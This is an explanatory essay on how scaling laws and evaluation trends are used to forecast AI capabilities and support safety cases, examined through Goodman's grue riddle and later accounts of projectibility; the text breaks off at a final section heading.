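# When Regularities in Machine Learning Support Prediction

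## Scaling fits, evaluation trends and safety cases

Researchers forecast the abilities of AI systems mostly by fitting a curve to the results of earlier systems and extending it. Some of these curves have held for years, but nobody can fully explain why, so it is hard to say how far to extend them or what should depend on the forecasts.

In a typical forecast from September 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score per model, fitted a straight line to scores plotted against release date. It used the 13 models released since September 2024 that had the top score when they came out, the last of them on 9 June 2026. Extended to 10 September, the line predicts a score of 165.6 for the next record-setter, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.2 to 171.2. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for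 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is not in Epoch's data.

One success of this kind proves little. The interval was so wide that it would have included a score no higher than June's record of 162.5. Epoch also re-estimates its scores as results come in, so the forecast and the outcome are not on exactly the same scale. Still, the central estimate was less than a point off, and the calculation used only scores and dates, with no account of how the models work. No complete account exists. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is coming, but they concede that the field has no unified framework to explain why or how neural networks learn what they do.

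### Pretraining loss and scaling fits

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the developer runs it over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that it gives a higher probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting "base model" predicts text that the developer held out of training. If the held-out text has $n$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of them before seeing it, then

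$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92 in natural logarithms, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes it as a common measure for AI developers because, he argues, most modern AI techniques use intelligence that comes from this one process of learning to predict. He describes the process as simpler than ordinary software engineering, and less interpretable.

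With that proposal, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

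Loss falls with scale in a regular way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues plotted it against computing power, amount of data and number of parameters, and found a power law in each case; the podcast CoRecursive reproduces the plots. In a power law one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, $y = c\,x^{-k}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log c - k \log x$$

This is the equation of a straight line with slope $-k$, so a power law plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in $x$ cuts $y$ by the same fraction. With $k = 0.3$, multiplying $x$ by 10 halves $y$, and multiplying $x$ by 100 quarters it.

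A scaling fit is a curve of this sort, fitted to training runs, that relates a result (usually loss) to compute, parameters or data. The standard form has three terms:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^a$ is the extra loss from the model being too small. It shrinks as the model grows, at a rate set by the exponent $a$. Likewise, $B/D^b$ is the extra loss from having too little data. $E$ is the loss that remains at any scale. Its value is chosen to match the runs, though it is usually interpreted as the part of the loss that arises because no reader could guess every next word. Because of $E$, total loss bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes as it approaches that value. The excess loss, $L - E$, stays straight as long as nearly all of it comes from only one of the other two terms.

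To use the formula, a developer trains small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, records their losses, and finds the values of $E$, $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ that best fit them. Putting in a much larger $N$ and $D$ then predicts the loss of a run before it happens. The formula also helps developers choose $N$ and $D$. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must train on less data. The predicted loss is lowest where $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$. Simon and colleagues count this guidance on allocating compute among the practical successes of deep learning theory so far.

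However, the formula predicts loss, which few people outside a laboratory care about for its own sake. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This does not mean that anyone can predict particular abilities from the curve. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but the formula does not connect those losses to those abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

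Loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar loss in OpenAI's data, as thezvi points out, but they are 27 points apart on Epoch's combined score.

### Trends in evaluation scores

For this reason, many forecasts start from downstream tasks, which test what a finished model can do. An evaluation trend is a curve fitted to the scores of successive models against their release dates. A scaling fit instead uses $N$ and $D$, which a developer can choose and vary one at a time. Release dates stand in for all the changes between models in chips, budgets, data, training methods, and the number of people working on these.

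One measure in wide use is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, devised it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and they timed people on most of them. They ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted a curve for the model's chance of success:

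$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success on a task with $t = h$, and $h is its time horizon. The estimated horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

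Kwa and colleagues plotted $\log h$ against release date and found a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Because only one axis is logarithmic, the line represents exponential growth, not a power law. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023, and noted that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A model is not dependable on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. In the 2025 data, the tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completed 50% of the time.

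The score in the opening example is a capability index, a single score computed from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 166, behind two joint leaders. Lee's comparison had Fable 5.1 at 164, so an ECI score should be cited with its date. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model's work will meet an employer's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

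### Where a forecast enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers state a main claim and split it into narrower claims until each is small enough for evidence to support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example whose main claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system would not give real help to attackers who use conventional methods, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The paper calls this an inability argument because it is meant to show that the system lacks the capability to do the harm.

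Much of the evidence for a finished model can come from testing, but Barrett and colleagues note that developers may want assurance before training begins, when there is no model to test. Suppose a developer has decided that a model with a time horizon under 25 hours on hacking tasks poses no unacceptable risk. Its current model has a horizon of 10 hours, and it plans to release the next one in 200 days. The safety case for the next model then includes the claim that its horizon will stay under 25 hours, and only an evaluation trend supports that claim.

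If the horizon doubles every 207 days, as it did between 2019 and 2025, the new model will reach about 20 hours and the claim holds. At the pace METR found for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the model will reach about 29 hours and the claim is false. Even if the rest of the case is flawless, its conclusion depends on which trend the developer extends. In safety-case terms, the faster estimate is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument, which the developer must either answer or accept as a remaining risk.

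A weak step can greatly reduce confidence in such an argument. For a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that developers can reach that level, particularly where a component depends on a judgement about an uncertain future outcome. Their figure applies to independent components that must all be true, and the required confidence might be lower where a claim has several separate lines of support.

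### Predicting within and beyond the data

Every fit has a fitted range, the span of scales, dates and conditions from which its data come. Interpolation is prediction within that range, and extrapolation is prediction beyond it. Epoch publishes its trend line as a table that marks which dates lie beyond the fitted range, and those dates begin just after 9 June 2026. The prediction interval widens from about 6 points in August 2025, near the middle of the data, to about 10 points by 1 January 2027.

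That widening understates the risk. Epoch computes the interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the scores and then adding the scatter of individual models around each line. Because all 500 refits are straight lines, the interval covers only uncertainty about which straight line is right and how far the next model will fall from it. No interval of this kind allows for a break, which is a change in slope, level or form that the earlier fit did not predict. Epoch's data contain an example. Before the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, the index was rising by about 6 points a year. Extending that older line to September 2026 gives roughly 145, some 20 points too low.

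Scaling fits face the same difficulty, since their purpose is to predict runs far larger than the ones used for the fit. Over a limited range of sizes, a formula with a floor $E$ and a power law without one can match the same runs almost equally well, yet give different predictions at larger sizes. A prediction can also be an extrapolation when $N$ and $D$ are within the fitted range, if the run uses a new mix of training data or a new tokenizer.

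Forecasters can test an extrapolation against earlier data. Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to the 2023–2025 models alone, without the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the record back to 2019. This agreement is evidence that the trend is more than an accident of a few recent models, but it cannot rule out a break in 2027. They also extended the full trend forward, which gave a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and warned that the trend might change and that their tasks might not represent real work.

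A regularity is different from its explanation and from the warrant it gives for a prediction. The regularity here is that loss has fallen along a certain curve in past runs. An explanation would identify what about text and neural networks produces a curve of that shape. Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to expect the next run to fall on the curve too. A regularity can warrant predictions before anyone has explained it. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with the empirical laws of Kepler and Boyle, and astronomers were predicting the positions of planets from Kepler's laws decades before Newton explained them. An explanation can also remove the warrant for some predictions. Under Boyle's law, a gas at constant temperature halves in volume when its pressure doubles, but the molecular theory that explains the law also explains why it fails in very dense gases.

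Researchers disagree about how far the regularities of deep learning can be trusted without an explanation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that they allow prediction, but typically only within closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies to objects on Earth and to the Moon's orbit. A developer about to train a model ten times larger than its last has to decide whether the larger model counts as a closely related setting.

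So there are two questions. The first is which regularities a forecaster may extend to new cases, since a regularity that is about to break can have as good a record as one that will last. The general form of this question is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. The second is how much may depend on the prediction when the people relying on it cannot say why the regularity holds.

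## Goodman's new riddle of induction

Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) was an American philosopher who wrote on logic, science and art. He first published his riddle in 1946, and its best-known form appears in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The riddle starts from the fact that observed cases support some generalisations but not others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) notes that if a piece of copper conducts electricity, this is some evidence that all copper does, but if a man in a certain room is a third son, this is no evidence that all the men in the room are. Both inferences go from "this A is B" to "all As are B", so their form cannot explain the difference.

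The copper generalisation also covers things that never happened. If a wooden spoon were copper, it would conduct electricity. But even if all the men in the room are third sons, it doesn't follow that another man would have been one if he had walked in. Philosophers call a generalisation like the one about copper "lawlike". Goodman calls a hypothesis "projectible" if its observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones. Most people can tell which of these two generalisations is projectible, but it is very hard to state a general rule for making the distinction.

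### Green and grue

Suppose a gemologist examines 1,000 emeralds before some time $t$ and finds them all green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for an odd property these emeralds share. An object is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue.

All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour. The ones in the gemologist's drawer are green and would stay green, and the ones still in the ground at $t$ would have to have been blue all along.

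For every entry in the gemologist's notebook that reads "this emerald is green", another could read "this emerald is grue" and be true for the same reason. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, the 1,000 emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two generalisations lead to different predictions about the next emerald, which nobody will examine until after $t$. If all emeralds are green, it will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because that is what "grue" means for an emerald first examined after $t$. The same evidence thus gives equal support to two predictions that cannot both be true. Any other colour except green could replace blue in the definition of "grue", so there are as many rival predictions as there are other colours.

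Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sees only two possible responses. Either the inference about green emeralds is bad too, which would mean giving up on induction altogether, or the two inferences differ in some relevant way that has to be identified.

A hypothesis is grue-like if, like the grue hypothesis, it agrees with a familiar hypothesis on every case so far and differs from it on later cases. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example from machine learning. A developer trains a neural network to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. The network might have learned to tell cats from dogs, or it might have learned a rule that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training photos perfectly,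 and a network can represent the second almost as easily as the first.

Nobody expects a real network to fail in this way. But Aaronson and colleagues point out that the classic theorems of learning theory cannot explain why it won't, because they assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A photo with a yellow pixel in that corner comes from a different distribution, and so does a training run larger than any before it.

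### The reply that "grue" mentions a time

The obvious objection is that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions a particular time. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed allowing only purely qualitative predicates in induction, meaning those whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. This rule would also exclude the generalization about third sons, since "in this room" refers to a place.

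Goodman's answer needs one more invented word. An object is "bleen" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is green. The two vocabularies then match up as follows:

| | Examined before $t$ | Not examined before $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Green object | grue | bleen |
| Blue object | bleen | grue |

The top row defines "green" for someone who knows only the new words. An object is green if someone examines it before $t$ and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is bleen. For a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Carnap's rule therefore excludes "grue" in English and "green" in the other language. Excluding every word that anyone could define by mentioning a time would not help either, because, as Speaks notes, every predicate can be defined that way.

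Appealing to simplicity runs into the same trouble, because how simple a claim looks depends on the language used to state it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates this with "all emeralds are green", which in the language of grue and bleen becomes the clumsy claim that all emeralds are grue before 1 January 2030 and bleen afterwards. Counting assumptions does not avoid the problem either. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, observes that anyone can combine all the laws of a theory into one symbol $\Xi$ and write the theory as $\Xi = 0$, so every theory can be counted as having exactly one assumption.

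Because the two vocabularies are symmetric, no test based on the form of a definition can separate "green" from "grue". Any such test that accepts one in English accepts the other in the grue language. It also follows that the simplest rule of induction, that "some As are B" supports "all As are B" for any A and B, is wrong.

The riddle does not show that "all emeralds are grue" is as reasonable as "all emeralds are green". Norton (2004) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that the symmetry between grue and green holds only while no other facts are brought in. We ordinarily have many such facts. For example, an emerald's colour comes from traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and the date on which someone examines the emerald does not affect them.

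A defender of the riddle might respond by rewriting the chemistry in grue-like terms as well, and then the physics, until no fact remained to break the symmetry. Norton thinks this would defeat the riddle in a different way, because two complete descriptions that match line by line are probably the same facts in two notations. For instance, physicists can add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing how any planet moves. If "all emeralds are grue" differed from "all emeralds are green" only in notation, the two would not make conflicting predictions.

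This seems right about what the symmetry can prove, but Norton's answer helps only someone who already has some generalisations to rely on. The claim that chromium colours crystals in the same way every year is itself a generalisation from past cases. A forecaster who extends a curve has to find a similar fact about the subject that favours one continuation over another.

### How the riddle differs from Hume's problem

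In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from the past to the future. Arguing that induction will work because it has worked so far is circular, since that argument is itself an induction. Hume concluded that people rely on induction out of habit.

Goodman accepted that induction has no justification of the kind Hume was looking for, and argued that deduction has none either. A logician defends a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and defends the rules by showing that they produce the deductions people accept on reflection. When a rule and a judgement conflict, one of them has to be revised. John Rawls later named this process "reflective equilibrium". Goodman thought induction needed the same treatment, which meant writing down its rules, and his riddle shows that the obvious first rule fails.

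An answer to Hume would not solve the riddle, even if it guaranteed that the future will resemble the past. If all emeralds are green, future emeralds will resemble past ones in being green, and if all emeralds are grue, they will resemble past ones in being grue. The guarantee is therefore useless unless we know in which respects the future will resemble the past. Scorzato thinks people may have to live with Hume's problem, that they cannot justify their expectations, but he finds Goodman's "much more disturbing" because it means they cannot explain their own assumptions. He proposes a solution, but acknowledges that after 70 years none is widely accepted.

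Part of the riddle is older than Goodman, who added the symmetry argument. Norton quotes the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, who warned in 1874 that a law with no failures up to a certain point may "then suddenly break down". For example, the formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, but for $n = 40$ it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A person can be misled by this pattern without inventing a new word.

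### Goodman's three classes of hypothesis

Goodman's own solution begins with definitions. A hypothesis is supported if at least one observed case agrees with it, and violated if at least one observed case contradicts it. It is exhausted if no unobserved cases are left, as when someone has asked every man in the room whether he is a third son.

The fourth term matters most. One hypothesis overrides another if the two conflict, their records are equally good, and the first uses better entrenched predicates, meaning ones that people have projected more often in the past. The green hypothesis overrides the grue hypothesis because people have used "green" in far more predictions than "grue". Whether entrenchment is a good reason to prefer a hypothesis, and what might replace it, is a separate dispute.

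With these terms Goodman divides hypotheses into three classes:

- A hypothesis is **projectible** if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. "All emeralds are green" qualifies.
- It is **unprojectible** if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden. "All emeralds are grue" belongs here, although nobody has ever observed a counterexample.
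- It is **nonprojectible** if it conflicts with another hypothesis, and both are supported, unviolated, unexhausted and not overridden.

The terms "unprojectible" and "nonprojectible" are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for forecasting. An unprojectible hypothesis has something wrong with it, while a nonprojectible one may be true, and its only fault may be that an equally good rival predicts something else.

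### Two curves with the same record

The riddle does not depend on odd words like "grue". Suppose that a developer has trained models over a thousandfold range of compute. Let $C$ be the compute of a run as a multiple of the smallest run, so that the data go from $C = 1$ to $C = 1{,}000$. Here are two scaling fits for the losses:

$$L_1 = 3\,C^{-0.05} \qquad\qquad L_2 = 1 + 2\,C^{-0.0834}$$

$L_1$ is a pure power law, and $L_2$ is a power law with a floor of 1. The numbers are invented, but both formulas are of standard types. Within the fitted range they never differ by as much as 1%:

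| $C$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.674 | 2.651 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 2.383 | 2.362 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.124 | 2.124 | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.893 | 1.928 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.504 | 1.632 | 8.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.064 | 1.355 | 27% |

If repeated runs of the same size vary by about 1%, these data cannot show which curve is right. The choice of curve hardly matters for a run ten times larger than any so far, but for a run a million times larger, the curves differ by 0.29. $L_1$ drops below 1 at about $C = 3.5$ billion and keeps falling, while $L_2$ stays above 1.

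Which curve looks simpler depends on which quantity is plotted. Plotting $L$ on logarithmic axes makes $L_1$ a straight line and $L_2$ a curve, while plotting $L - 1$ does the reverse, so straightness alone is not a reason to choose $L_1$. Similarly, "green" looks simpler than "grue" only to people who start from "green" and "blue".

More precise data would help up to a point. $L_2$ is almost 1% lower than $L_1$ at around $C = 30$, so a developer who measured losses to within 0.3% could tell them apart. But a curve with a lower floor would still fit. For example, $0.2 + 2.8\,C^{-0.0543}$ stays within 0.15% of $L_1$ over the fitted range and gives about 1.11 at $C = 10^9$. As the measurements improve, the curves of this type that still fit differ less and less.

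On these runs alone, and if neither form is better entrenched, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both nonprojectible. Other experiments could favor one form. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports how well several formulas, fitted to results from smaller datasets, predicted results from larger ones. In all ten comparisons of loss, five for language models and five for translation models, the power law with a constant had a smaller error than the pure power law. For the language models, its error was roughly 10 to 20 times smaller. These results come from outside the runs that the developer was trying to extend, and they are a good reason to prefer the form of $L_2$.

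### Curves with a kink

A third curve has a closer resemblance to grue. Let $L_3$ be the same as $L_1$ up to $C = 2{,}000$ and then fall twice as steeply on logarithmic axes:

$$L_3 = \begin{cases} 3\,C^{-0.05} & \text{if } C \le 2{,}000 \\ 3 \cdot 2{,}000^{0.05}\, C^{-0.1} & \text{if } C > 2{,}000 \end{cases}$$

The curve whose slope doubles at the kink gives about 0.55 at $C = 10^9$, roughly half the value of $L_1$. A curve whose slope halves there instead gives about 1.48. More precise measurements between $C = 1$ and $C = 1{,}000$ cannot distinguish these curves from $L_1$, because all three are identical over that range.

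Goodman's symmetry also applies to the objection a forecaster may raise that the number 2,000 is arbitrary. We can define a new measure of compute, $C^*$, which equals $C$ up to 2,000 and $C^2/2{,}000$ beyond it. In terms of $C^*$, the third curve is the plain power law $3\,(C^*)^{-0.05}$, and $L_1$ has a kink at 2,000.

Some facts break this symmetry. $C$ is proportional to the number of arithmetic operations in a run and, at a fixed price per operation, to the bill, while $C^*$ corresponds to nothing that anyone counts or pays for. A forecaster therefore has good reason to treat $C$ as the natural measure, but this does not show that loss plotted against $C$ has no kink. Nobody has ever found an emerald that turned blue at a set date, whereas kinked curves are common in machine learning.

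Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for them, the broken neural scaling law. It consists of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend, or "break", it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $x$ is the quantity that increases, such as compute or data, and $y$ is the measure of performance. The constant $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches, and $b$ sets the overall height. The break is at $x = d$, and a smaller $f$ makes it sharper. Well before the break, the last factor is close to 1 and $y - a$ falls as a power law with exponent $c_0$, while well after it the exponent is $c_0 + c_1$. With $a = 0$, $b = 3$, $c_0 = c_1 = 0.05$, $d = 2{,}000$ and $f = 0.1$, the formula reproduces $L_3$ with a slightly rounded corner. At $C = 1{,}000$, it differs from $L_1$ by less than 0.001%.

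The formula's inventors acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for it. They tested its predictions instead. It was the most accurate of five formulas on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, and no other formula was best on more than 14% of either. However, the points used for fitting usually reached the region around a break. The results therefore show that the formula can extend a curve once a break is visible in the data, but not that it can predict a break before then.

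Caballero and colleagues tested this limit by training small networks to add four-digit numbers. They used training sets of between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. At around 415 examples, the error began to fall along a much steeper power law. They could predict the later part of the curve only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past this break. They then simulated the same curve without noise, to imitate an unlimited number of runs, and the fit still needed data from training sets as large as 415 examples. They concluded that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the largest run, there is no known way to predict what comes after it.

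*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that the broken law makes reasonable predictions on a wide range of tasks, but describes such extrapolations as inherently uncertain. Choosing between a straight line and a kinked one for an evaluation trend means deciding whether progress has been steady or has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines this question for several measures.

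Kinks also occur outside small networks that do arithmetic. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares training algorithms for language models using a formula with two power laws, $L = a + b\,C^{-c} + e\,C^{-f}$, instead of the standard one. When $b$ and $e$ are positive, this curve can only become shallower on logarithmic axes as compute grows. It can therefore describe a slowdown, but a forecaster who used it would rule out a curve like $L_3$ before looking at any data.

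## Accounts of what makes a regularity projectible

A forecaster who rules out a kinked curve before looking at the data needs a reason. Goodman's riddle shows that neither a curve's fit to past data nor the form of its equation can supply one. Philosophers have looked for the reason in the past use of our words, the kinds of things there are, facts specific to a subject, how people sample their cases, and how simple their hypotheses are. On all of these accounts, "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but philosophers knew in advance that they wanted this result. The fall of loss with compute is a harder test because nobody yet knows which curve is projectible.

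In the earlier example, the developer's runs stop at $C = 1{,}000$ and fit the pure power law $L_1$, $L_2$ with its floor, and $L_3$ with its kink. At $C = 10{,}000$, these curves predict losses of about 1.89, 1.93 and 1.75, respectively.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own rule was to prefer the better entrenched predicate. He let new terms inherit entrenchment from broader ones, because otherwise the rule would reject every new scientific term. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains this inheritance in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986), which restates Goodman's theory for machines that learn. "Uniform in colour" is broader than "green", and "type of jewel" is broader than "emerald". Combining the broader terms gives "all types of jewel are uniform in colour", which Goodman called an overhypothesis. Red rubies and purple amethysts support it, and it lends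 support to the claim that all emeralds are green. This overhypothesis is false, because diamonds come in several colours. Russell's more careful version is that if many stones of one type have the same colour, the rest will too. Diamonds don't contradict this version, because a large sample of them would not all have the same colour.

Russell notes that Goodman was systematising what people do and did not try to justify the rule, but there is a case for it. Russell suggests that a word stays in a language because it helps people predict things. Knowing whether something is green, for example, helps people predict whether it is a plant or an animal, and whether a fruit is ripe. If useless words tend to disappear, the words that remain will tend to be projectible, and a word's long history of use is indirect evidence, from many earlier predictions, that it is projectible.

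Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), concluded that the theory does not solve the riddle, and gave counterexamples both to the theory as a whole and to parts essential to it. Hatef, in *Projectibility and Science* (2024), points out a relativist consequence. If the right induction depends on which words a language has entrenched, people who had always said "grue" would be right to expect blue emeralds. A defender can answer that a community that kept projecting words of this kind, such as "green until 1872 and blue afterwards", would already have been wrong each time one of the dates passed.

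Machine learning researchers have had little time to weed out poor measures in this way. They have used perplexity since the 1970s, but the best-known plots of loss against compute date from 2020, and METR published the time horizon in 2025. Many of the forecasts that could discredit these measures cannot be checked yet. A measure can also become popular because a well-known laboratory uses it, and Goodman's rule counts projections whether or not they came true.

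The rule still excludes $C^*$, the invented measure of compute that makes $L_3$ look like a plain power law, because nobody has projected it. It helps less in choosing between $L_1$ and $L_2$. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor in 2020, but the formula that researchers now treat as standard includes one. A developer who relied on past use might therefore have preferred $L_1$ in 2020 and $L_2$ today, based on the same runs.

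### Natural kinds and similarity

In 1969 the philosopher W. V. Quine tried to explain projectibility by something more basic than our habits of speech. He proposed that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind, and he explained kinds by similarity. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than two grue ones do, since one of the grue pair might be green and the other blue. People can trust their sense of similarity up to a point because evolution shaped it. Animals that grouped things in ways that led to bad predictions left fewer descendants.

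Kinds would also explain why scientists can sometimes generalise from very few cases. One of Hatef's examples is Erwin Chargaff, who studied DNA from only nine types of organism and concluded that all DNA contains as much adenine as thymine. If DNA is a kind whose members share their basic properties, nine types may be enough to support that conclusion.

But evolution rewards survival, and a way of grouping things can help an animal survive without matching any real division in nature. Hatef collects evidence that everyday judgements of similarity are poor guides for science. People say that an ellipse is like a circle but not that a circle is like an ellipse, although resemblance should be mutual, and they tend to sort plants and animals by their uses. He answers that scientists go beyond these judgements. Colour once played a large part in classifying elements, but chemists now use atomic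 number, a property people have no instincts about.

That answer looks circular, since science relies on induction, which presupposes that we can already tell good predicates from bad ones. Hatef replies that our reasons for thinking scientific kinds are real come from philosophical arguments, not from scientific method. He admits that the circularity returns if those arguments depend on induction, and it is hard to see how they avoid it. The best-known argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true, is also an inference from a good record to something beyond it.

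The developer needs to know whether a much larger model belongs to the same kind as the small ones. Developers judge this by the training recipe, counting two runs as alike if they share a network design, a training method and a mix of data. This is a sensible way to group runs, but it may be closer to sorting elements by colour than by atomic number. Chemists have a theory of what makes two samples the same element, whereas machine learning has no accepted theory of which features of a recipe determine the shape of its curve.

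### Features that humans cannot see

Quine's argument gives people a reason to trust the predicates that seem natural to them, but Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that it gives them no reason to distrust all other predicates. His evidence comes from neural networks that classify images.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. In one famous case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at first thought networks made such mistakes because they had learned noise, or accidental details of their training photos.

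Buckner describes two findings by Ilyas and colleagues from 2019 that count against this. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary photos well. Removing the features behind the mistakes from the training photos produced networks that were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photos. Accidental details of one set of photos would not have helped with another, so at least some of the time the networks were relying on patterns that run through ordinary photos and that people cannot see. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even into giving the same wrong label.

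These patterns are projectible for ordinary photos, however unnatural they seem to us. Similarly, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people.

A feature's predictive success does not settle what kind of feature it is. Besides signal and noise, Buckner recognises artifacts, which come partly from the method of observation and can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photo is a good guide to the sun's position, even though the streak of light was not in the landscape. While he was living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when he cycled through one particular forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. An aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. Predictions from an artifact work only while the process behind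 it stays the same, so locating the sun from lens flares can fail when the photographer changes the lens.

Buckner suggests looking for the cause of a suspicious feature. Engineers traced a checkerboard pattern in computer-generated images to an interaction between one network setting and the data, and found ways to reduce it. Researchers can also try very different methods on the same data and see whether the feature reappears, or they can intervene on the feature. For example, a medicine that stopped Buckner's auras would have left the forest unchanged, which would suggest that the auras did not come from the forest.

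Loss is an average over many tokens, and nobody perceives it by reading a model's output, but on Buckner's view this is no objection to a scaling fit. A better reason for doubt is that the curve's shape might come from something the developer happened to keep fixed, such as the tokenizer or the held-out text. Repeating the runs with other choices would test that. Interventions can support scaling fits, because a developer can change the compute and measure the effect on loss. Evaluation trends cannot get this kind of support, because nobody can change a model's release date while holding everything else fixed.

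### Local facts

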